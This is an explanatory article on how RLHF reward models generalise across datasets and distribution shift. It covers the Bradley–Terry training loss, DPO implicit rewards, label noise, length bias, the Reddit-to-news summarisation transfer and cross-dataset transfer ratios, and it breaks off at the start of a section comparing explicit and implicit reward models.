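# How reward models generalise across datasets and distribution shift

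## What a reward model is and what can change around it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a piece of text and returns a number meant to represent how good the text is. Developers of language models use reward models for tasks where people can recognise quality more easily than they can define it, such as writing a faithful summary or a helpful answer. People, or sometimes other language models, pick the better of two outputs, and the developers train the reward model to predict those picks. This technique is a central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) discusses RLHF alongside a newer method that rewards a model for answers a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. Reward models are used for the many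 tasks where no such program exists.

A reward model is useful for scoring new text that people have not labelled. This text can differ from the training pairs in several ways, and a reward model generalises to the extent that its scores stay good despite those differences.

### From a choice between two summaries to a score

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI showed hired labelers a Reddit post and two summaries of it and asked which summary was better. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first date, a cycling trip to the beach. One machine-written summary mentions the girl, the beach and the question of what to bring. Another, slightly longer, also mentions the cycling and his nerves. A preference pair consists of a prompt (here the post), two responses to it and a label showing which one was preferred. The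 team released 64,832 of these comparisons.

The reward model reads the prompt x together with one response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). To get from two numbers to a prediction about a choice, most researchers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Suppose the longer beach summary scores 1.2 and the shorter one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and the formula gives a 69% chance that a labeler prefers the longer one. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

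Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the choices people actually made become more probable. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real winner:

loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

where σ is the same S-shaped function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If the labeler did choose the longer summary, the loss on this pair is 0.37. If the labeler chose the shorter one, it is 1.17, and the correction to the parameters is correspondingly larger. The developers average this over all pairs, usually passing through the data only once, because more passes tend to overfit. The formula has lasted: Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, still give it as the standard objective.

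The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it would be the same if the summaries had scored 10.2 and 9.4. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues fixed it after training by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Each prompt also has its own arbitrary zero point, since adding 5 to every score for only the beach post would not change the loss. So the training data provide little evidence about whether a summary scoring 2 for one post is better than a summary scoring 1 for another.

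### What people use the scores for

The simplest use of a reward model is ranking finished outputs, for example to compare several models or to remove poor examples from training data. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists filtering machine-generated training data among the main applications. The outputs often come from models built after the labelers did their work, and they may concern subjects missing from the reward model's training prompts.

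Best-of-n sampling gives the reward model's judgement more influence, because a language model writes n responses to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic most often used n = 16 when they gathered data this way. The top response of 16 sits, on average, at about the 94th percentile of what the language model writes, as ranked by the reward model. The errors that matter are therefore those among high-scoring responses, which are rare in ordinary training pairs. When Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, their reward model picked the response people preferred less often as the threshold rose. They suspected a mixture of causes, including that good responses are harder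 to tell apart and that their dataset held few of them.

The most demanding use is training. Here the language model that writes the responses, called the policy, goes through reinforcement learning: it writes, the reward model scores, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

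In this formula, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, π₀ is the same probability for the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The log term, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues explain that the penalty is partly meant to stop the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model was trained on.

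Labelers judge responses from one distribution, and the optimised policy then creates another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, compares this to covariate shift, the statistical term for a change in the inputs a model receives. If the policy produces a style or length that was rare in the training pairs, the reward model has to extrapolate, and the policy moves towards whatever the extrapolation favours. Past some point the score can keep rising while the outputs get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

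### The concern in 2018

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) described the problem before anyone had built large language models of this kind. Their research agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, written mostly at DeepMind, concerned agents that act in an environment, such as a video game, and learn from a reward model trained on a user's feedback. They observed that machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they were trained on, but they wanted a reward model to be accurate "off-policy, on states the agent has never visited".

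They gave two reasons. An agent should have an incentive to try good courses of action that it has not yet tried, and to avoid bad ones. Both require a sensible score for something that has not happened. The second is more troubling because feedback given only after the agent has done something harmful comes too late.

Leike and colleagues also thought the problem was worse for the reward model than for the policy. An agent that performs badly in new surroundings can sometimes recover through further training if the reward model still works there. If the reward model has failed too, further training optimises for the wrong thing. They did not claim to have a principled solution, but as stopgaps they suggested detecting unfamiliar inputs and handing those to a human, or widening the training data until it covers every relevant case. For a language model, the "state" is roughly a prompt and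 the text written so far, and there are so many such states that covering every relevant case seems hard to achieve.

### Prompts, responses and preferences can all shift

Data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training pairs, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The usual held-out test set is a part of the original dataset that was not used for training, so it is in-distribution. A good result on it shows that the reward model has learned the preferences in that dataset, but not whether what it learned applies to other data. Sources can differ in several ways, and a drop in accuracy has a different explanation for each.

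In a **prompt shift**, the inputs change while the way of making responses stays the same. For example, a reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts might have to score the same summariser's summaries of news articles. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) uses this change as a controlled case because the same labelers judged both kinds of summary. The change is not completely confined to the inputs, since a summary of a news article will itself sound like news.

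In a **response shift**, the prompts come from the same source, but a different person or model writes the responses. For example, a newer model might summarise the same kind of Reddit posts, perhaps more fluently or in more detail. Lin and colleagues create such a shift deliberately by having another model answer the prompts of an existing dataset. Reinforcement learning creates one as a side effect, because training changes the policy that writes the responses.

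In a **preference shift**, the standard behind the labels changes. Given the same two summaries of the beach post, a labeler told to reward coverage will probably choose the longer one, and a labeler told to reward brevity the shorter. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that how to trade off length against coverage is an arbitrary decision.

A preference shift differs in kind from the other two. When a news article replaces a Reddit post, a sufficiently good reward model could still find the right ranking. When only the standard changes, the reward model gets the same input and must return the same scores, so it now misranks any pair it used to rank correctly whose label has flipped. Better generalisation cannot help unless the input indicates the new standard. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, the prompt signals which kind of answer the user wants. A request for a precise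 legal definition of armed robbery goes with a terse, formal definition, while a request for something to use in a safety workshop for teenagers goes with a chatty explanation of the same crime. The best answer changes with the prompt, and the reward model could use that signal to change its ranking.

Labeling standards can change even within a single project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports putting helpfulness first when collecting training data, but asking labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Bai and colleagues told workers to pick the more helpful response in one dataset and the more *harmful* response in another, so the response picked in the second dataset is the one to avoid.

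Most real changes of dataset involve all of this at once, which is why Lin and colleagues label their tests across public datasets a "mixture". Le and colleagues note that even two datasets that both claim to measure helpfulness may differ in their prompts, response styles, annotation protocols and preference policies. Someone who trains on the conversations of Bai and colleagues and tests on UltraFeedback, whose preference labels come from the language model GPT-4, has changed the questions, the models answering them and the judge, so they can't tell from a drop in performance which change caused it.

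### Two places to read a reward from

The reward models described so far are explicit. A developer takes a language model, adds a small linear layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text into one number, and trains the whole model with the loss given above.

A policy can also do the job. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method (DPO for short) that trains the policy on preference pairs directly and skips the separate reward model. They began from the goal of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, for which the best possible policy has a known form:

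π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains, β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], is the implicit reward: how much more probable the response has become through training, on a logarithmic scale, times β. DPO puts this expression into the ordinary reward-model loss in place of the score. (Lin and colleagues print the DPO loss without these inner logarithms, although their formula for the implicit reward has them; the version with logarithms is the correct one.)

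Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made one summary eight times as probable as before and the other half as probable. Their implicit rewards differ by 0.1 × log 16, or about 0.28, which implies a 57% chance that the first is preferred.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward function that the Bradley–Terry model allows, up to a constant per prompt that doesn't affect comparisons between responses. The proof covers what explicit and implicit reward models can express, but it does not guarantee that two such models trained on the same finite set of pairs will agree about a text outside it.

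### Accuracy, calibration and the noise in the labels

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the labelled winner higher. Random guessing gives 50%. A correct ranking counts the same whether the two scores differ by a little or a lot.

Calibration measures how closely a reward model's confidence matches its accuracy. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, define confidence on a pair as the larger of the two Bradley–Terry probabilities, which increases with the gap between the two rewards. Out of 100 pairs with a confidence of 0.8, a calibrated model ranks 80 correctly. To summarise calibration across a test set, they sort the pairs into ten bins by confidence and take the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each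 bin. For example, a bin with an average confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.65 has a distance of 0.15. The expected calibration error is the average of these distances, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin.

Neither accuracy nor calibration can replace the other. A model that is 50% confident about everything and right half the time is perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration still matters for training a policy, because the algorithm responds to the size of the scores as well as their order. Bai and colleagues checked their models' calibration against the Bradley–Terry curve. They found a close match for a model trained on helpfulness data and slight under-confidence for one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. They concluded that the scores could be trusted to reflect human choices, "at least on-distribution with the training set".

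Both measures treat the label as correct, but labels are noisy. Inter-labeler agreement, the rate at which two people choose the same winner, shows how noisy they are. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers on their team agreed with each other 73% of the time and with their labelers 77% of the time. Bai and colleagues gave workers much more latitude, and researchers and workers agreed about 63% of the time. In the earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labelers picked the best of four summaries, so chance agreement was 25%; the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the hired labelers 46% of the time.

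A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which labelers agree with each other, because the model can learn the majority view, which predicts an individual labeler at least as well as another individual does. If labelers are interchangeable and any two agree on 73% of pairs, a model that always picked the majority's choice would match a single labeler between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. At 63% agreement, the range is 63% to 75%. This model could therefore lose ten points in moving from the first dataset to the second only because the labelers disagree more, and a raw comparison of accuracies would make the loss look like a failure to generalise.

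## The original test: from Reddit posts to news articles

Stiennon and colleagues trained their models on comparisons of Reddit summaries, then tested them on CNN/DailyMail, a standard dataset of news articles with short summaries. They reported that the reward model agreed with labelers about news summaries nearly as often as labelers agreed with each other, and that labelers rated the policy's news summaries almost as highly as those in the dataset.

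Only the first of these two results is about how well the reward model judges news summaries. The policy learned from the reward model's scores on Reddit posts, and its training was over before it summarised any news articles, so the reward model's scores on news had no effect on the policy's news summaries.

### A fairly mild shift

All the training comparisons concerned a narrow range of Reddit posts. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset are about relationships, and 54% come from a single forum, r/relationships. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that this raised doubts about how general their models were, and offered the news results as reassurance.

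The researchers built reward models with 1.3 billion (1.3B) and 6.7 billion (6.7B) parameters. Each started as a language model they had fine-tuned to write Reddit summaries. They trained three to ten versions with different random seeds and kept the one that did best on held-out comparisons from the same project, so they didn't use news articles to select the model either.

The researchers trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles, rather than the reverse, because a model trained on news could do well by learning to copy. Reporters put the main facts at the top, so a program that copies the first three sentences of an article already produces a good summary. Copying the opening sentences doesn't work on Reddit. One post in their examples opens with the writer's age, her boss's age and the fact that she has two jobs, and only later gets to the mistake she wants advice about.

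Much stayed the same between the two tests. The task was still to summarise a short English text, and the same research team trained and checked the labelers. The instructions changed slightly. For news, labelers were told to put less weight on fluent sentences, because the reference summaries were originally bullet points, and less weight on whether a summary matched the intent of the original. The underlying language models had also been pretrained on a large scrape of the web, books and Wikipedia, which almost certainly included plenty of news writing. Only the human comparisons came exclusively from Reddit.

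So failure on news would have been a bad sign, but success is fairly weak evidence that a reward model can handle harder shifts, such as a different task or a different standard for judging answers.

### The policy's news summaries

Labelers rated news summaries from 1 to 7. These are the average scores for the larger models and the comparison summaries, in order of length:

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Overall score |
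|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B pretrained model, with examples in its prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B policy trained with human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model fine-tuned on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries from the dataset | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, an 11B model fine-tuned on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

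The most important comparison is between the models that scored 4.41 and 5.25. Both started from the same pretraining, and neither was fine-tuned on news. The first was trained only to imitate Reddit summaries, and on news it did slightly worse than a pretrained model given only some examples in its prompt. The second was then trained further against the reward model, and what it learned at that stage also helped on news.

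It did so even though the Reddit-trained policies received at most 512 tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one), while the news-trained 6.7B model could take up to 1,999. It also relied less on copying than T5 did. Stiennon and colleagues measured how much of each summary repeats the article's word pairs in order, and found 51% for this policy and 69% for T5.

But the scores in the table rise in the same order as the lengths. Longer summaries cover more, and coverage correlated closely with the overall score. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that 100 more characters added 0.38 points to the Reddit-supervised model's score and 0.87 to the human-feedback policy's. The improvement from 4.41 to 5.25 came with 48 extra characters, which at those rates are worth between 0.2 and 0.4 points, so length probably explains about a quarter to a half of the improvement.

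They also suggest that the policy would have scored even higher if it had written longer summaries. That seems likely, but the size of the gain is hard to estimate. The lengths of the policy's summaries had a standard deviation of only 30 characters, and the references were 139 characters longer than its average, so estimating its score at that length would mean extrapolating far outside the data.

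Being almost as good as the reference summaries is also less impressive than it sounds, because labelers rated the references well below the first three sentences of the article. This surprised the researchers, so they went through the ratings by hand. In 20 of 143 cases, labelers had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the reference. In 13 of those 20 cases, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that the reader had seen the headline. In 10 of the 20, the reference included information that was not in the article.

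### The reward model's news rankings

Stiennon and colleagues tested the reward model itself on pairs of summaries from their news-trained 6.7B model. These summaries were much longer than those from the Reddit-trained models, so the test involved a shift in responses as well as prompts.

The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with a labeler, with standard errors. The last column is for a judge that always picks the longer summary.

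| Pairs of summaries from | Another labeler | 6.7B reward model | 1.3B reward model | Longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3B supervised model | 68.6 ± 1.7 | 70.8 ± 1.8 | 65.8 ± 2.0 | 54.4 ± 1.3 |
| Reddit, 6.7B supervised model | 70.8 ± 2.6 | 69.7 ± 1.1 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 56.9 ± 0.6 |
| Reddit, 6.7B human-feedback policy | 60.4 ± 5.9 | 62.3 ± 2.1 | 57.4 ± 2.0 | 55.8 ± 2.2 |
| News, 6.7B news-trained model | 66.9 ± 4.3 | 66.5 ± 1.3 | 64.8 ± 1.4 | 62.4 ± 1.4 |

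On news summaries, the larger reward model agreed with a labeler 66.5% of the time, three or four points less than on the supervised models' Reddit summaries. Agreement was lower still, at 62.3%, on Reddit summaries from the trained policy. Changing the model that wrote the summaries therefore reduced agreement more than changing from Reddit to news. This may partly reflect how hard the trained policy's summaries were to compare, since labelers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time on those pairs.

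The paper gives two figures for the smaller model's agreement with labelers on news, 62.4% in the main text and 64.8% in the appendix. The first may be a copying error, since 62.4% is also the appendix figure for length, but this is a guess. The difference affects how much scale appears to have helped, because the larger model's advantage on news is 4.1 points by the main text and 1.7 by the appendix.

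These models' pretrained knowledge alone does not seem to be enough to rank the news summaries. Stiennon and colleagues also ranked the summaries by the probability that the 6.7B Reddit-supervised model assigned to each one. This ranking agreed with labelers only 47.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, even though the reward model had started from a model of that kind. ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with the reference, agreed with labelers 55.2% of the time.

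### How much of it is length

The last column of the table gives some reason to doubt that the reward model transferred. On Reddit, the larger reward model beat the longer-summary rule by 13 to 16 points on the supervised models' summaries, but on news it led by only about four points. The lead shrank mostly because the rule was more accurate on news, where labelers chose the longer summary more often.

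The reward model also favoured longer summaries, giving the longer one the higher score in 64.7% of the news pairs, compared with 54.3% and 60.3% in the two sets of supervised Reddit pairs. A preference for length learned on Reddit would therefore have helped it on news, and the test can't show what would have happened on a dataset where longer summaries were worse.

Could length be all that it was using? This is unlikely. Suppose the reward model picks the longer summary 64.7% of the time, labelers do so 62.4% of the time, and they have nothing else in common. They would then agree when both picked the longer summary or both picked the shorter:

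0.647 × 0.624 + 0.353 × 0.376 ≈ 0.54

The actual agreement was 66.5%, so the reward model and the labelers had something in common besides length that added about 12 or 13 points. The calculation probably understates the role of length a little, because it ignores how *much* longer one summary was, and both the model and the labelers may have responded most strongly to large differences. The same calculation for the 6.7B model's Reddit pairs predicts 51% agreement, while the actual figure was 69.7%. What the reward model learned apart from length seems to have carried over to news, but with some loss.

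The test also never compared an ordinary summary with the article's first three sentences, which labelers rated highest of all, because all the news pairs came from one model. On Reddit, the larger reward model scored the human reference above the opening three sentences 56% of the time. If it had the same preference on news, it would often have scored the worse summary higher.

### Correcting for noisy labels

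The reward model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as a second labeler did (66.9%). Stiennon and colleagues don't estimate how often it picked the summary that was actually better, but their figures allow the rough estimate that follows.

Assume that every pair has a better summary, that each labeler finds it with the same probability q on every pair, and that their mistakes are independent. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

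a = q² + (1 − q)²

With a = 0.669, q comes out at 79%. A model that finds the better summary with probability p agrees with a labeler at the rate

m = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

and solving the two equations for p gives

p = 0.5 + (m − 0.5) / √(2a − 1)

The 6.7B reward model's corrected accuracy on news is 0.5 + 0.165/0.581, or about 78%, compared with about 71% for the rule of picking the longer summary. On the two sets of supervised Reddit pairs, the reward model gets about 84% and 81%, so by this estimate the move to news lowered its accuracy by between two and six points.

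These numbers are imprecise. The agreement rate between labelers on news has a standard error of 4.3 points, and shifting the rate by one standard error in either direction puts the reward model's figure between 75% and 83%. For summaries from the trained policy, the equivalent range is 72% to 91%, which is too wide to be very useful.

The assumption that all pairs are equally difficult is a bigger worry, because some contain an obvious mistake and others are close to a tie. In the extreme case, labelers would be unanimous on some pairs and choose at random on the rest. An agreement rate of 66.9% would then mean that 34% of the news pairs had a clear winner. The reward model would have to get 99% of those right to reach 66.5% overall, and the longer-summary rule would need 87% to reach its own overall rate. The same agreement rates therefore fit both a reward model that is wrong on a fifth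 of all pairs and one that is almost never wrong on pairs with a clear winner. The truth is presumably in between, but the agreement rates alone don't show where.

The assumption that mistakes are independent is also doubtful. The reward model learned from these labelers' judgements, so it may share their biases. If the labelers and the model both overvalue length, they will agree for the wrong reason, and no correction based on agreement can detect this.

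The appendix offers a partial check. At least three labelers judged some of the news pairs, and their majority vote is less noisy than a single opinion. The larger reward model agreed with the majority 80.0% of the time (± 6.1), and the longer-summary rule did so 57.5% of the time (± 7.7). Under the assumptions above, the expected figures with three voters are about 72% and 67%. This suggests that the reward model is clearly better than the length rule, and perhaps better than the simple correction implies. But the percentages for the automatic measures are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests that they come from only around 40 pairs.

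### What the reward model had learned

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward models on summaries they had altered in known ways. These tests used Reddit material, so they are not evidence of transfer, but they give some idea of what the models had learned that could transfer.

In one test, labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and other labelers compared the two versions without knowing which was edited. According to the appendix, people chose the improved version 85.6% of the time and the 6.7B reward model chose it 83.7% of the time. (The main text gives slightly lower figures for both.) The reward model chose the improved version about as often as people did when the edit made the summary longer (89.2% of the time), but only 66.0% of the time when the edit made it shorter, compared with 76.2% for people. This is a more direct sign of length bias than the agreement rates,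 because the shorter version was meant to be better.

The reward model was good at some things unrelated to length. When the researchers swapped who did what in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher 97.4% of the time. But the reward model could also miss a plain error. One summary, about a friend who smashed the writer's phone, ended with the loss of "a good friend". When an editor changed this to the loss of a good phone, the reward model's score fell by 0.64, which amounts to a 35% chance that the correction was an improvement.

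The most telling case for generalisation involves r/tifu, a forum where people tell embarrassing stories about themselves. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of r/tifu summaries, although people posting there are not asking for advice. The 1.3B reward model scored the original summary higher than the altered one only 34.3% of the time. Most of its training posts came from people with relationship problems, who very often do want advice, and it had apparently learned that a good summary ends with a request for it. Such a request is a spurious feature, meaning that it goes along with the preferred answers in training but isn't what makes them better. A change in the type of Reddit post was enough to mislead the model, without any move to news articles.

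The 6.7B model avoided this mistake 74.5% of the time. But it did worse than the smaller model at choosing between a post's title and the same title written out twice. It scored the single title higher 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model.

### Later tests of the policy on the same shift

Lin and colleagues later repeated the Reddit-to-news test on reward models. Other researchers have used the same test to examine the other claim, which is about the policy.

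Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, considered the original news test a rare exception, since most work evaluated models on the kind of input they had trained on. But they criticised it for not separating the contributions of the different training stages. They trained the 7B LLaMA model on the same Reddit comparisons, tested it on the same news dataset, and had GPT-4 choose between each summary and the human reference. They also tested instruction following. Across these tasks, reinforcement learning against a reward model generalised better than supervised fine-tuning, and its advantage grew as the test data moved further from the training data. However, it also made outputs sampled for the same input much more similar to each other.

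The first half of this result is consistent with the improvement from 4.41 to 5.25, although the base model and judge were different. More recent evidence is mixed. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) again used the Reddit comparisons, with two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They measured the win rate, the percentage of cases in which the language model GPT-5-nano chose the trained model's summary over the human one.

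With Llama, supervised fine-tuning on Reddit gave a win rate of 36% on news. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on Reddit raised this to about 60% with PPO and 59% with GRPO, even though neither the policy nor the reward model had seen the news articles in training. With OLMo, the same steps raised the win rate from 39% to only 42% with PPO and 43% with GRPO, so the benefit on news depends heavily on the base model.

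PPO also lowered Llama's win rate on Reddit itself from 60% to 44%, so the model did better on news than on the material it had trained on. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this partly to forgetting and to PPO's known instability, and they warn against reading the better result on news as a sign of general skill at summarising.

They conclude that methods which learn from a fixed set of comparisons, such as DPO, specialise too much in the source data. Their evidence is the generalisation gap, which is the win rate on Reddit minus the win rate on news. For Llama, the gap was 32 points with DPO and 4 with GRPO. But the two models did almost equally well on news, at 58% for DPO and 59% for GRPO. DPO's gap was larger because it won 90% of the time on Reddit, compared with 63% for GRPO, and it seems strange to count this against DPO. Another DPO run on Reddit data alone does support their conclusion,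 since it kept a high win rate on Reddit but won only 38% of the time on news. On OLMo, the gaps for both kinds of run were about one point.

The gap between the two win rates here also reflects the difference between the reference summaries, so it doesn't isolate the model's loss of skill. The model is compared with Reddit users' own summaries in one test and with news highlights that have known defects in the other.

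To see what would close the gap, Karouzos and colleagues then had a stronger language model write summaries and used those as the preferred answers. Fine-tuning Llama on the stronger model's summaries of Reddit posts raised its win rate on news from 36% to 44%, while fine-tuning it on summaries of news articles raised the rate to 83%.

Even that 83% may overstate the model's quality. A DPO version trained on the stronger model's news summaries tended to summarise quite different articles in the same way, beginning with "The article discusses" and going on to what the author argues or describes. Exact matching found this pattern in about 10% of its summaries and about 0.2% of the human ones. The judge did not penalise the repetition, and the researchers had checked its judgements against people's only on question answering.

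## Testing on other preference datasets and on public benchmarks

The move from Reddit posts to news articles is only one transfer, in one direction. To see how typical its result is, researchers have trained a reward model on each of several datasets and tested it on the others. Public benchmarks compare reward models that developers have already released. They cover far more models, but the people who run them don't control the models' training data.

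### Three training sets and six test sets

Lin and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets. HH-RLHF (HH) contains the conversations that Bai and colleagues collected. UltraFeedback takes its prompts from many public sources and its labels from GPT-4. Chatbot Arena comes from a website where visitors ask two language models a question and vote for the better answer.

They tested each model on a held-out part of its own dataset, on the other two datasets, and on three more that they did not use for training in this experiment. These three are Nectar, which has general questions with labels from GPT-4; WebGPT, which has answers to questions from a forum for simple explanations; and the summary comparisons by Stiennon and colleagues. The table gives the pairwise accuracy, in per cent, of explicit reward models built from Gemma-2B, a small language model.

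| Trained on | UltraFeedback | HH | Arena | Nectar | WebGPT | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.73 | 57.98 | 74.38 | 69.70 | 62.17 | 62.47 |
| HH | 63.92 | 70.42 | 67.35 | 68.93 | 59.50 | 55.22 |
| Arena | 66.24 | 54.17 | 74.13 | 67.78 | 59.08 | 58.73 |

Every figure is above 50%, so each model learned something that carried over to every other dataset, but how much carried over varies a lot. The Arena-trained model gets 54.17% on HH, which is barely better than guessing, while the UltraFeedback-trained model gets 74.38% on Arena.

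It would be a mistake to compare these two numbers directly, because HH is a harder dataset to predict. Even a model trained on it reaches only 70.42%. A fairer measure is how much of the achievable lead over chance a model keeps when it comes from elsewhere:

transfer ratio = (accuracy of the transferred model − 50) / (accuracy of the target-trained model − 50)

For Arena to HH this is 4.17/20.42, or about 0.20. For UltraFeedback to Arena it is 24.38/24.13, or about 1.01. These are the ratios for all six transfers between the three training sets:

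| Trained on | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH | Tested on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 1 | 0.39 | 1.01 |
| HH | 0.50 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Arena | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1 |

The ratio is useful because noisy test labels have little effect on it. Under the assumptions behind the noise correction for the news test, noise shrinks every model's lead over chance on a given dataset by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

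It also has weaknesses, because the target-trained model can be a poor standard of comparison. Arena is the smallest of the three training sets, so a ratio of 1.01 means that UltraFeedback was as useful as a fairly small number of Arena votes, and a model trained on more votes might have scored higher. The second decimal isn't reliable either. Averaged over three training runs, the Arena-trained model scored 75.3% on Arena, which would bring the ratio down to 0.96. The target-trained model can also learn quirks of its dataset that have nothing to do with quality, and it is unclear why a transferred model should match it on those.

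### Why one direction works better than the other

Transfer between two datasets can be much better in one direction than the other. A model trained on HH keeps 72% of the achievable lead on Arena, but a model trained on Arena keeps 20% on HH. A fixed distance between each pair of datasets would not explain this difference, since transfer would then be about equally good both ways.

Dataset size explains some of the pattern. Lin and colleagues list 22,000 pairs for Arena, 115,000 for HH and 340,000 for UltraFeedback, and the UltraFeedback-trained model was the best of the transferred models on every test set. But the HH-trained model did worse than the Arena-trained one on both UltraFeedback and the summaries, even though HH has five times as many pairs as Arena.

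Label noise explains less of these results than one might expect. The noise in Bai and colleagues' labels lowers every score in the HH column, including the 70.42%, so it can't explain a ratio as low as 0.20. Models trained on HH also did reasonably well on Arena, even though noisy training labels should make HH a poor dataset to learn from.

Who did the labelling doesn't seem to be decisive either. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 and Arena's from people, and this is the transfer that lost nothing. HH and Arena both have human labels, and Arena to HH is the worst of the six. Nectar shares its judge with UltraFeedback, and some of its prompts too, but the UltraFeedback-trained model beat the HH-trained model there by less than one point. (Nectar also borrows prompts from HH, so it is not entirely out-of-distribution for either of them.)

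More recent numbers show a similar asymmetry in larger models. As a reference point for another experiment, Le and colleagues trained explicit reward models from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the original labels of three helpfulness datasets: the helpful part of HH, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3, which has graded preferences from several human annotators. Their accuracies give these transfer ratios, with Llama first and Qwen second:

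| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on HH (helpful) | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 1 | 0.48 / 0.39 | 0.86 / 0.80 |
| HH (helpful) | 0.61 / 0.53 | 1 | 0.79 / 0.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.72 / 0.67 | 0.65 / 0.61 | 1 |

HH is again the hardest target. Transfer from UltraFeedback to HH has improved from 0.39 to a little over 0.6, perhaps because the base models are larger, although the two teams may also have used different parts of HH. HelpSteer3 has fewer than 18,000 training pairs and the helpful part of HH has more than 115,000, but they transfer about equally well to UltraFeedback. This is further evidence that dataset size is not the main factor.

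Preferred responses in the helpful part of HH average only 56 tokens, compared with 275 in UltraFeedback and 389 in HelpSteer3. A model trained on long, detailed answers has to judge short conversational turns on HH, where what it learned about structure or thoroughness may rarely apply. However, this wouldn't explain why transfer is better in the reverse direction, from HH to datasets with longer responses, and the datasets differ in many ways besides length.

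Harmlessness seems to transfer better than helpfulness. Le and colleagues report that, across both kinds of dataset, a model trained on another dataset's original labels scored on average 5.2 points below one trained on the target dataset. The average gap for helpfulness was about 8.4 points, which implies an average of about 2 for the three harmlessness datasets.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) removes some of the confounding. Its experiment used 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, trained only a final scoring layer on top of a frozen Llama model, and tested every version on the same UltraFeedback prompts and responses, with one strong reward model supplying all the test labels. The results still differed by training set. The size of the reward gaps between paired responses and the "connectivity" of the training data helped explain why.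 Connectivity is roughly how well the training comparisons cover the comparisons that matter in the test set. A broad dataset may cover most of a narrow one even though the narrow one covers little of it.

Training on the target dataset remains the safest choice. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tested another set of three datasets, HH, UltraFeedback and a curated mixture called Skywork, and for most test sets the best model was the one trained on the same dataset.

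### Explicit against implicit reward models

Lin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the implicit reward model in a DPO-trained policy transfers as well as an explicit one. They trained both kinds on the same preference pairs, starting from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B.

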